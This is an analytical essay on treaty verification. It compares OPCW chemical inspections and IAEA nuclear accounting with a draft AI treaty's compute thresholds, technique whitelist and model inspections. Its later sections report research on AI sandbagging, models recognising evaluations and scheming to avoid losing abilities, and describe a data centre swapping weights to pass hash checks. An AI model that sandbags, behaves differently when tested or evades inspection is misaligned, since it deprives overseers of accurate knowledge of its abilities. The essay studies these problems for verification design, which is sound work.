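Suppose a company makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells it to ink manufacturers. The plant must declare its production because it exceeds the one-tonne threshold, and accept inspections because it exceeds the ten-tonne threshold.

The company reports to its own government, which reports to the OPCW. By about the start of November, the government declares that the plant plans to make 40 tonnes in the coming year, when it will make them and for what purpose. By the end of March, it declares what the plant made, used, imported and exported in the previous year. If the company wins a large order in June and wants to make more than planned, the government must declare the extra production at least five days before it starts.

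The declaration also gives the plant's owner, address, building and capacity, and says whether the equipment makes only thiodiglycol or can switch to other products. Capacity is useful to inspectors because a company that could make 400 tonnes and reports 40 needs to account for the difference. For domestic sales, the government names the type of industry that buys the chemical and, if possible, the final product. For exports, it names the countries. Since 2000 the company has been able to sell thiodiglycol only to buyers in member states.

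The OPCW must inspect the plant within a year of the first declaration and may then return up to twice a year. The plant would stay open to inspection for some time after cutting production, because the threshold applies to any of the previous three years as well as the next. If it made 40 tonnes in 2026 and 8 tonnes a year after that, the OPCW could inspect it until the end of 2029.

An ink manufacturer that mixes five tonnes of thiodiglycol into its products would also have to be declared, since mixing counts as processing, but it would not receive routine inspections. The finished ink generally does not have to be declared if it contains little thiodiglycol. A plant making 900 kg of thiodiglycol a year would not have to be declared either, although that is enough to make a substantial amount of mustard gas. Making mustard gas would still violate the treaty, but routine inspections would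 not detect it.

### Novichoks and the lag in the lists

In March 2018 a novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Novichoks were not on any schedule at the time, so the poison counted as a chemical weapon only under the general-purpose criterion.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding novichoks to Schedule 1, and Russia made its own proposals. The members approved both sets of changes on 27 November 2019. These were the first changes to the lists since the convention began in 1997, according to *Looking ahead*, an essay on a blog about victims of chemical warfare. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

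Declarations took longer still. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set 2 October 2020 as the deadline for declaring work with the new chemicals that was planned for 2021. Reports on past work only had to go back to 7 June 2020.

Until then, a defence laboratory that made novichoks to test gas masks did not have to report them, count them towards its country's one-tonne limit or give notice before sending them abroad. OPCW inspectors and laboratories also concentrate on scheduled chemicals, and countries base their export controls on the lists, according to *Looking ahead*.

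A government with a secret novichok programme would probably not have declared it even if the agents had been on the list. The delay in listing them mainly deprived inspectors of information about legal work, which would have made unexplained work easier to recognise. *Looking ahead* points out that OPCW-designated laboratories still quickly identified unscheduled novichoks after both the Salisbury attack and the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020.

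The Navalny case came ten weeks after the amendment took effect, and the new entries did not cover the agent. The drafters had tried to anticipate new agents by listing whole families of chemicals. One entry can cover every compound that shares a basic structure, with any combination of the side groups named in the entry. But a chemist can still design an agent outside the listed families, and amending the lists again would be difficult while relations between the major powers are so poor. The essay therefore recommends that the OPCW pay more attention to unscheduled chemicals instead of waiting for another amendment.

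### FLOP thresholds as a proxy for danger

The AI draft's 10^22 FLOP threshold resembles the Schedule 2 thresholds, since it triggers reporting and monitoring. Its 10^24 limit is closer to the one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals, although the agency can grant exemptions from it. The rule that clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must be in declared facilities resembles the rule for unscheduled chemical plants, because it depends on what the equipment could do rather than how the owner uses it.

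But a tonne of phosgene is as poisonous today as it was in 1915, whereas the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model as methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain assumed in the draft, the FLOP needed for a given ability would fall about twelvefold in 27 months, the time it took to add novichoks to the list. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2.

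The draft addresses some ways of gaming the count. A developer could train with lower-precision numbers, which make each operation less demanding, so the draft counts either the raw total or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Fine-tuning counts as training, but computation used to run a finished model does not, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could become a problem. OpenAI's o-series models, first released in 2024, showed that a model can do better on hard problems by computing for longer before it answers.

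The chemical thresholds also vary with the substance, from 1 kg for BZ to 200 tonnes for methanol. The draft applies the same FLOP thresholds to a protein model and a chatbot, then relies on case-by-case exemptions to account for the differences. Separate caps for different kinds of model would be closer to the chemical schedules. Developers of clearly narrow models would then know their duties in advance, and the agency could focus on difficult cases such as medical language models.

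### Changing a threshold

Technical changes to the convention, including changes to the schedules, follow a faster procedure than amendments to its main text. Under Article XV, in NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*, any member can propose a change. The OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within a further 90 days, it is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. An objection sends the decision to the next session of the Conference, where all members can vote. The Conference tries for consensus first but can decide by a two-thirds majority.

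Under Article III of the AI draft, the agency's Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that must be declared and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council approves an extension.

| | Chemical schedules | Thresholds in the AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a change | Any member | The agency's Director-General |
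| When it takes effect | Usually 9 to 12 months later if nobody objects | At once in an emergency |
| If nobody acts | The change stands once the objection period ends | The emergency change ends after 30 days |
| If one state objects | The Conference decides | The United States or China can end the change alone |

The AI draft's emergency power would make the first response much faster. If a laboratory found a way to train a dangerous model with 10^23 FLOP, the agency could lower the limit that day. But a month later, a government whose own company had made the discovery could restore the old limit by refusing its consent. By contrast, Russia, which Britain accused of the Salisbury attack, could delay the novichok amendment by objecting to it, but could not have blocked it if two-thirds of the voting members wanted it.

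The drafters could instead keep an emergency change in force until both council members voted to end it. This would protect against a deadlock, but it would also let an official impose a lasting restriction on American or Chinese industry against the wishes of that country's government. Neither government seems likely to accept this. A longer emergency period, perhaps six months, might be easier to agree on.

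Sudden changes would also affect legitimate work. A hospital group could be halfway through an approved run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP when the limit fell to 10^23. The draft does not specify what would happen to the run. The OPCW faced a milder version of this problem with novichoks, and it let facilities already working with them continue while their governments updated the declarations. An AI agency could likewise let runs continue if it had already examined their methods, and stop only those that relied on the new discovery.

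### A list of what is allowed

Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only methods on the draft's AI Technique Whitelist, which the agency maintains. The draft's definition of methods includes the design of the neural network, the procedure for adjusting its weights, the selection of training data and the division of work among chips, but not ways of prompting a finished model. Inspectors check the training code against the list before they approve a run. The agency can also approve a set of small changes in advance, so that developers need not stop for each one.

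A list of banned items lags behind dangerous inventions, as the chemical schedules lagged behind novichoks. A list of permitted items instead delays useful inventions, because nobody can use a new method in a monitored run until the agency has approved it. This suits the draft's main concern, since delaying a useful method does much less harm than a mistake that leads to superintelligence. The list of permitted items also helps inspectors detect restricted research, because Scher and colleagues would treat an unfamiliar method in the code as evidence of it.

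The whitelist would not remove the lag entirely. It does not apply below 10^22 FLOP, where much of the testing of new methods could happen. A method that looked harmless when the agency approved it could also become dangerous when combined with other methods or better data. The agency would then need to remove it quickly, but the emergency power in Article III does not mention the whitelist. The agency could still pause a class of training runs if monitoring showed worrying abilities, which might be enough if someone noticed them in time.

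The harm to legitimate research depends on how quickly the agency answers. AlphaFold 2 introduced a new network design for protein structures and used less than 10^22 FLOP, so a project like it would not need the whitelist. But to train a version with ten times as much computation, the researchers would first need the agency to approve the design. The agency would have to judge whether the design could also improve general-purpose models, and reviewers of the transformer could easily have got that wrong in 2017. Officials would probably be slow to approve it, because they would take the blame for approving something dangerous but not for delaying a better drug-discovery model.

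The agency could reduce this drawback by approving a method for only one kind of data. For example, it might allow a new design to be trained on protein sequences but still prohibit training it on ordinary text. Inspectors would already have access to the training data, so they could check this condition before a run.

### Controlled and prohibited research

The draft cannot rely on a whitelist for research below the monitored threshold, because nobody would be checking the code. Article VIII instead lists four kinds of restricted research: better ways of training general-purpose systems, training methods that would escape monitoring, advances in making AI chips, and the design of better chips. It also restricts any other research that would "materially advance toward ASI". An unlisted dangerous method would therefore still be restricted, just as novichoks were illegal in 2018 although they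 were not listed. But researchers might not realise the method was restricted, and inspectors might not be looking for it.

The agency's Research Controls division would divide restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue if the researcher's government monitored it and made it available to the agency for review. Prohibited research would have to stop, and members could not fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think a ban would fail without restrictions.

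Controlled research is roughly comparable to work with Schedule 1 chemicals, which members can do in small amounts under supervision. The chemical convention has no equivalent of the prohibited class. Even sarin is legal in small quantities for protective work, because people who design gas masks and antidotes need to test them against the real agent. AI safety researchers may similarly need to train a small model with a forbidden method to learn how inspectors could recognise it. The draft's permission for safety evaluations applies to the training limits in Article IV, but does not clearly extend to research prohibited under Article VIII.

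Article VIII also gives no criteria for deciding which class a piece of research belongs to. The chemical annex gives criteria for its schedules, so a company can see why thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2 and phosgene in Schedule 3. An AI agency could publish similar criteria, such as whether a method works across many fields and how much computation it saves. It would have to be more careful about publishing details of prohibited methods, since a precise list would show anyone outside the treaty which ideas were worth trying.

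The draft sets no deadline for telling a researcher whether a project is restricted, or for deciding whether to whitelist a new technique. The chemical treaty's time limits for evaluating proposed changes would be worth copying, with much shorter periods. If the agency missed a deadline, the project could stay on hold while the agency explained the delay to both council members. This would put some pressure on officials without allowing an unexamined method.

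## Routine inspections of chemical plants, and testing a sample against testing a model

The OPCW uses routine inspections to check whether the thiodiglycol plant's declared figure of 40 tonnes is true. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, by UKNA, the British government office that handles the treaty, explains to companies what to expect.

### From selection to final report

The OPCW picks plants with an algorithm that takes into account how risky a plant appears from its declaration and how long ago it was last inspected. British Schedule 2 sites have averaged one inspection every three or four years. UKNA says it is impossible to give a figure for Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants.

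Plants that handle more dangerous chemicals get less notice of an inspection. The OPCW must warn the government at least 120 hours before inspectors reach a Schedule 3 or unscheduled plant, and at least 48 hours before they reach a Schedule 2 plant such as the thiodiglycol maker. For a Schedule 1 facility, the minimum is 24 hours before the team arrives in the country. Forty-eight hours is enough time to find the invoices, but probably too little to dismantle a production line and scrub the pipes.

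Two to four inspectors usually come. They are full-time OPCW staff, and the host government has to accept each of them beforehand. In Britain, two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down normally escort them. At the airport the escorts read the team's mandate, which names the plant and the aims of the inspection, and check the equipment against an approved list. The team must then reach the plant within 12 hours of landing. The mandate generally asks inspectors to verify that:

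- the plant's activities match its declaration
- the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and, above all, does not make any
- nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to prohibited purposes

*Chemical Industry Inspections*, an escort training manual from India's National Authority, lists checking for diversion as an aim only for Schedule 2 plants. It describes a visit to an unscheduled plant as usually "in the nature of a site tour".

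Companies do not declare their manufacturing processes, so inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant. The company therefore starts with a briefing of up to three hours on the site's layout, products and safety rules. The inspectors then walk round the production lines and control rooms, and usually ask to see disused plants, waste treatment, warehouses, laboratories and the first-aid room. Judging by UKNA's checklists, they look for corrosion-resistant reactors, vapour detectors, air filters, high-security fencing and the medicines on site. A solvent plant may have ordinary reasons for a glass-lined reactor, but inspectors would ask why its first-aid room also held nerve-agent antidotes.

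Inspectors next check the plant's records, which cover the three previous calendar years at a Schedule 2 plant and one year at Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants. For scheduled chemicals, they work out a mass balance, which compares what came in or was produced with what left or stayed. Suppose the thiodiglycol plant began the year with 3 tonnes in its tanks and made 40. It sold 38 tonnes, sent 1 tonne to waste treatment and had 3.5 tonnes left in December. That accounts for 42.5 of the 43 tonnes, so half a tonne is missing. A spill, a faulty scale, a lost invoice or theft could explain the gap. The inspectors go through production logs, delivery notes and sales invoices to find the cause.

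The inspection can last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or unscheduled plant. The team then has another 24 hours to write its preliminary findings, which the company and the government can discuss before the inspectors and the government sign them. A final report usually follows within two weeks. It grades any discrepancies:

| Marking | Typical reason | How common |
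|---|---|---|
| Gather further information | An old address, the wrong owner, a miscounted number of plants | Common |
| Issue requiring further attention | An undeclared plant doing declarable work, or quantities that are far out | Relatively few worldwide each year |
| Uncertainty | Missing records or refused access, so that inspectors cannot complete the mass balance or rule out Schedule 1 production | Very rare |

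The "uncertainty" marking puts the burden of proof on the plant. Inspectors can record an uncertainty without evidence of misuse if the company cannot produce the records they need to confirm its declaration. Other members may take the marking as a sign that the country is breaking the treaty, and the company can face prosecution under British law.

### The record since 1997

The OPCW had completed 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, an average of about 173 a year, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). It planned 241 a year before the pandemic and 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, including 130 at plants making chemicals not listed in the treaty's schedules.

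In November 2025 the members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW (2025)). India, which hosts a large share of them, had pressed for the old number in its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). The OPCW's Executive Council took up the 2027 budget again in October 2026, so the number of inspections for that year may have changed. The OPCW is short of money, and 32 members were behind on their contributions when the budget passed. Verification of every kind accounts for about €33 million of the €83 million budget for 2026.

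The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) and India's National Authority's *Verification* break their countries' inspections down by class of plant:

| Class | UK organisations declaring, 2025 | UK inspections, 2025 | UK inspections, 1997–2025 | Indian inspections, 1997 to November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 15 |
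| Schedule 2 | 9 | 0 | 48 | 100 |
| Schedule 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 52 |
| Unscheduled | 66 | 3 | 93 | 226 |
| Total | – | 4 | 172 | 393 |

Britain also received one inspection of old chemical weapons in 2025. All five inspections ended with no unresolved issues. Inspections have shifted towards countries with growing chemical industries. India had one inspection in 1997 and 24 in the first eleven months of 2024. The number of British organisations declaring unscheduled plants has fallen from 153 in 1998 to 66.

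UKNA describes serious discrepancies as rare but gives no worldwide percentage. A discrepancy rate would mostly measure how carefully companies fill in forms, since wrong addresses are so common.

### What a clean record proves

Thousands of mostly uneventful inspections are good evidence that declared plants generally do what their owners say. Inspections also make cheating at such a plant riskier, because a company would have to falsify several sets of records that inspectors can compare, and customers and suppliers keep their own copies of many invoices.

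The deterrent is weaker at unscheduled plants, where inspections are infrequent. Britain had 47 inspections of such plants between 2015 and 2025, while an average of 79 organisations declared them each year. An organisation had roughly a one in 18 chance of an inspection in any year, although the period includes the pandemic and some of the plants were too small to be inspected. If one of these plants secretly made a weapons chemical for six months, inspectors would have about a 3 per cent chance of arriving during the work, though they might still notice something in the records later.

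Small quantities are harder to check. Britain asks organisations to report Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals even below the treaty's thresholds, and 253 did so in 2025. The government passes these figures on as national totals, so OPCW inspectors cannot trace them to a particular warehouse. Tear gas is checked even less. Members must declare which types they hold for police use but do not have to accept regular inspections of the stocks, as the OPCW's head complained in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

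The biggest gap is that governments decide which sites to declare, and inspectors can't tell from those sites how many others exist. In Syria, the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that everything the government had declared had been destroyed, including more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. But it could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons.

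The Assad government fell in December 2024, and inspectors have since visited sites it never declared. A sample from one of them tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. More than 100 locations may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme, and 19 of the 26 questions that OPCW staff raised about Syria's declaration were still open in March 2026, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In June the new government added facilities, munitions and storage sites to the declaration, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights organisation.

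Inspectors can't always act on a good lead in time. In August 2025 former members of the programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security concerns delayed the visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that may have come from them. Syria is investigating.

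Routine industry inspections are therefore weak evidence that a whole country is complying, however many of them find no violations. A government with a secret weapons plant could let inspectors into every commercial site it has declared.

### Testing a chemical sample

Records can be forged, so inspectors may also ask for a sample. At the thiodiglycol plant, they might choose a reactor or a waste pipe and watch an employee draw liquid from it. They would then test it for traces of mustard gas or any other undeclared scheduled chemical.

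The usual method is gas chromatography with mass spectrometry. A chemist heats a tiny amount of the prepared sample until it becomes vapour, and a stream of gas carries it through a long, narrow tube coated on the inside. The coating holds some molecules back longer than others, so different substances come out at different times. A beam of electrons then breaks the molecules into charged fragments, which the instrument sorts by mass. Each substance produces a characteristic pattern. Mustard gas gives its strongest signal at mass 109 and a weaker one at 158, the mass of the whole molecule.

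Software compares the pattern and the time with entries in the OPCW's reference database. A match on both is strong evidence. The software can hide unrelated results to protect trade secrets. A validation group examines additions to the database and held its 62nd meeting in September 2026, according to Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. The OPCW's laboratory supports the analysis for routine inspections and field missions (*The verification regime's implementation by the OPCW Technical Secretariat* (2024)).

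Inspectors normally analyse industry samples on site. If that is impossible, they can send them to a laboratory in the OPCW's worldwide network of designated laboratories. To earn and keep its designation, a laboratory must pass proficiency tests, in which the OPCW sends it samples containing undisclosed chemicals and gives it 15 days to identify them. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that is absent, which discourages guessing.

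In serious cases, the OPCW has two laboratories test samples independently, as it did with the tear gas samples from Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators had collected those samples, so OPCW staff also checked the chain of custody, the record of who had held them since.

Sampling can also miss a chemical if inspectors test the wrong pipe, and a search for scheduled chemicals will not detect an unscheduled poison. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said analyses of samples from Alexei Navalny's body showed he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin originally found in a South American frog. Chemists once studied it as a painkiller but gave up because the safe dose was too close to the lethal one. The OPCW's Director-General described it as more toxic than VX, yet it is not on any of the schedules.

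OPCW inspectors only occasionally take samples at industrial plants, mostly at Schedule 2 plants. Sampling requires up to six inspectors and about 20 square metres of laboratory space. In Britain, one inspection of an unscheduled plant included sampling in 2024 and one in 2025, out of nine such inspections. Most inspections therefore rely on the plant tour and the records, with the possibility of sampling as a deterrent.

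### What an inspector could sample from a model

Suppose the hospital group has its exemption and runs its diagnostic model in a declared data centre. The obvious sample is the file of weights. A short calculation turns the file into a hash, a string of characters that in practice changes if any weight does. An inspector could compare this hash with the hash of the file the agency approved to confirm that the two files are the same. This comparison is more precise than any chemical test, but it doesn't show what the model can do.

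To learn that, inspectors would have to run the model and score its answers. They might ask it to diagnose illnesses, then to write software or design a chip, and compare its scores with the maximum set in the exemption. This would be easy for a protein-structure model, because it can't be asked to write software. The medical model and the coding model are both language models, which are much harder to assess.

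Mustard gas produces the same pattern in a chemical analysis whether the sample comes from an ink factory or an army depot. A language model's score, however, depends on how the tester words the question, how many attempts and which tools the model gets, and how much computation it may use. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability.

For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models through simulated attacks on computer networks. Raising the computation limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words that a model reads or writes) improved results by up to 59 per cent. The gain required no special skill from the operator, and the researchers saw no sign that it was levelling off.

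An inspector with a small budget could therefore find that a model scores well below its permitted maximum, while its owner could get it well above that maximum by spending ten times as much. The treaty could fix a standard budget, just as chemists agree on a standard method, so that inspectors in different countries would get comparable scores. But the standard would not limit what the owner spent after the inspectors left, so the maximum would need a generous margin.

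Inspectors also have to consider that someone may have trained the model to deliberately perform below its real ability, which is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers from the same institute and their colleagues, describes an experiment in detecting this. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged in certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Checking only the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one, and methods that examined a model's internal workings sometimes raised false alarms.

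This contest was close to a proficiency test for AI inspectors, and the inspectors did not pass. But the second team could recover the hidden abilities by training the models further, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring back full performance. Models whose abilities had not been deliberately hidden sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that anyone had cheated.

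For an exemption, that ambiguity may not matter much. If brief training makes a medical model good at software engineering, the model is too close to the boundary, whether its owner hid the ability or the model learned it during the test. The agency's standard could allow inspectors to train a copy for a fixed number of hours and require the copy to still score below the maximum. Companies would object to giving foreign inspectors that much access to the weights. A cheater with more time and better data could also improve the model more than the inspectors did.

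### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of a model carrying out tasks than on plain conversations.

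Later results suggest that this affects what testers see. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports that in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, the model's output included a suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour sometimes increased.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found something similar in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across their tests. But the model also behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. In early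 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

These experiments measured how models behave, whereas an exemption would mostly depend on what they can do. The most relevant evidence on ability comes from *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), for which Apollo gave models an arithmetic test along with documents about the consequences of the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 99 per cent of the problems when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but only 34 per cent when they indicated that a score above 50 per cent would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills.

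A maximum score in an exemption would create a very similar incentive, since a model that scored too high would lose its approval. Nobody knows how often a medical model would respond this way, and the experiment used a scenario designed to provoke the behaviour. Inspectors could reduce the risk by mixing test questions into ordinary hospital traffic, so the model would be less likely to suspect a test. This would work for medical questions, but a sudden request to design a chip would stand out.

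Inspectors learn more from a model's high test scores than from its low ones. If a supposedly medical model designs a good chip, they can be confident that it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the inspectors may have prompted it badly or used too little computation. Chemical inspectors have a milder form of this problem. Finding sarin in a sample proves it was at the plant, but a sample without sarin only rules out the pipe it came from.

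### Checking the training instead

Besides testing a model's answers, inspectors could examine the code, data and computation that produced the model, as Scher and colleagues' draft already provides for monitored runs. OPCW inspectors likewise examine a plant's records far more often than they test its chemicals. A model cannot influence these checks by recognising a test, because they do not depend on its answers.

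Inspectors can sample training data in a fairly literal sense. DeepSeek-V3, which took about as much computation as the hospital group's run, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, far more than any team could read, but inspectors would only need to read a random selection. If one document in a thousand is of a forbidden kind, 3,000 random documents give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That number is the same for a collection of any size, so a small team using software could do the check in a few days. It would reliably catch a developer who had added a library of programming textbooks to the X-rays.

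The result is only as reliable as the data the developer hands over. A company could show inspectors one dataset and train on another, so inspectors would need some way to link the data to the weights, such as repeating part of the training run. They would also need records from the start of training. An inspector who saw only the records of Med-PaLM's medical step would have found only medical data. Developers trained many models before any treaty existed, and no inspector watched the first step of that training.

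Even complete training data may not reveal everything a model will learn from them. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed one model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and used them to train a second model. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal in about 12 per cent of answers before this training and in more than 60 per cent after it. An inspector reading the numbers would have found nothing about owls. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or very similar weights. It also concerned a preference, and it is unclear whether general reasoning ability could pass between models in the same way. Until this is known, an agency could reasonably require developers to declare any training data that another model wrote.

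A rule on missing records would help more than any single test. The OPCW can mark a plant with an "uncertainty" if its records are inadequate, even if nobody can show that it did anything wrong. An AI agency could likewise suspend an exemption if the developer could not account for its data, code or chip time. Honest companies would find this expensive but manageable, since they already keep most of these records to diagnose failed runs. The rule would exclude models of unknown origin, which hospitals might want because they are free.

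The OPCW's notice periods would not work for AI models. A model with 540 billion weights, the size of the one behind Med-PaLM, takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in under 15 minutes. A data centre with 48 hours' notice could replace a forbidden model with the approved one, pass the hash check and switch back after the inspectors had left. The agency would need a continuous record of which file the chips were running, from equipment the operator could not alter. This would resemble the IAEA's cameras and seals more than the OPCW's occasional visits.

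## Accounting for nuclear material, and whether computing power can be accounted for

The IAEA's cameras and seals support a system of accounts. A state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check that the material is where the records show it. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, diversion under the standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, includes removing material from peaceful use "for purposes unknown". A state therefore has to answer for missing material it cannot explain, even if inspectors have not proved that anyone was building a bomb.

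Accounting for nuclear material avoids much of the argument about intention that arises in hard cases under the chemical convention. An AI agency would have the same advantage if it could audit computing power, because it could check whether a data centre had stayed within its limit before deciding what each model was for.

### Significant quantities and detection times

Under INFCIRC/153, as quoted by the IAEA, safeguards aim for the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agency has put numbers on both "significant" and "timely". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the making of one explosive device cannot be ruled out. The time limits for detection depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

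Two materials matter most. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share to about 4 per cent for most power reactors. At 20 per cent or more, the uranium counts as highly enriched. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and reprocessing plants extract it from the spent fuel. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA glossary, and the detection goals from Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

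| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

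Inspectors have more time with spent fuel because it is intensely radioactive and a state must first extract the plutonium. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment, which leaves some uranium-235 in the waste, so a bomb-maker must start with more uranium-235. Almost two tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel contain 75 kilograms of it. The conversion times assume that the state has already tested its secret workshops and built every other part of the bomb. Even so, the one-month goal is longer than the 7–10 days a state would need to convert stolen plutonium metal for use in a bomb.

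The quantities are also disputed. Cochran (1998), in *Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear Safeguards*, called them far too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, and by his account the same design with only 3 kg would have exploded with the force of about 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg includes an allowance for material lost during manufacture, which Cochran thought implausibly generous for modern machine tools. So the figure is partly a convention, like the AI draft's 10^24 FLOP, but inspectors have worked with it for decades.

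INFCIRC/153 also lets a state ask the IAEA to exempt some material, such as gram quantities in measuring instruments, or plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off too much heat to be practical in a bomb. An inspector can measure whether either condition holds. If the state then stores or processes exempt material together with safeguarded material, it must put the exempt material back under safeguards. An AI treaty could copy this rule, so that a medical model would lose its exemption once its owner merged it with a general model or used it to train one.

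### How inspectors balance the books

The IAEA divides nuclear sites into material balance areas. Each is a building, or part of one, where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. Typically once a year, the operator measures all the material inside and works out a balance like the one at the thiodiglycol plant:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If a building's records list 415 kg of plutonium and the staff measure 412 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

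Accounting for nuclear material is easy at most power reactors, because fuel arrives in metal assemblies with serial numbers and inspectors count them. Plants that handle powders, liquids and gases have to estimate. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) attribute material unaccounted for (MUF) to powder stuck in equipment, waste that is hard to measure, poor estimates, incompetent operators and theft. MUF can also be negative, when staff measure more material than the records show. Inspectors cannot rule out theft until someone finds the cause of a shortfall.

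Inspectors independently verify some of the operator's measurements. After measuring a container, they can seal it, and if the seal is intact on the next visit, they usually don't need to measure the contents again. Cameras monitor places where someone could remove material unnoticed, such as spent fuel pools.

The IAEA glossary lists some of the ways a government could cheat. The government could falsify shipping records, replace fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, it could also take small amounts and let them pass as ordinary MUF.

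### A plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year

That last method works best at large reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel in acid. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the expected measurement error at such plants was 1 per cent in both 1990 and 2001. For 8 tonnes of plutonium, that gives a standard deviation of about 80 kg, so roughly two-thirds of yearly balances would be within 80 kg of the true amount.

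The IAEA's outside advisers recommended a detection probability of at least 90 to 95 per cent, with false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time. At the 95 per cent level, the calculation for this plant runs as follows:

1. If nobody takes anything, the MUF still varies around zero. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors must ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.
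2. If someone takes exactly 132 kg, measurement error is as likely to push the result below the alarm level as above it, so the thief has an even chance of escaping.
3. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger.
4. The smallest loss that meets both conditions is therefore 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 263 kg.

That is 33 significant quantities. Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg, which implies slightly less plutonium passing through the plant. If someone took a single significant quantity, the yearly balance would raise an alarm about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing.

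Lowering the alarm level would catch more thefts but cause more false alarms, which interrupt production. Kuperman and colleagues note that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off. The IAEA conceded that it could not meet its goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity at such plants. For a time it used a weaker goal based on what its instruments could detect, but Lyman found no mention of that goal in the criteria the agency issued in 1991.

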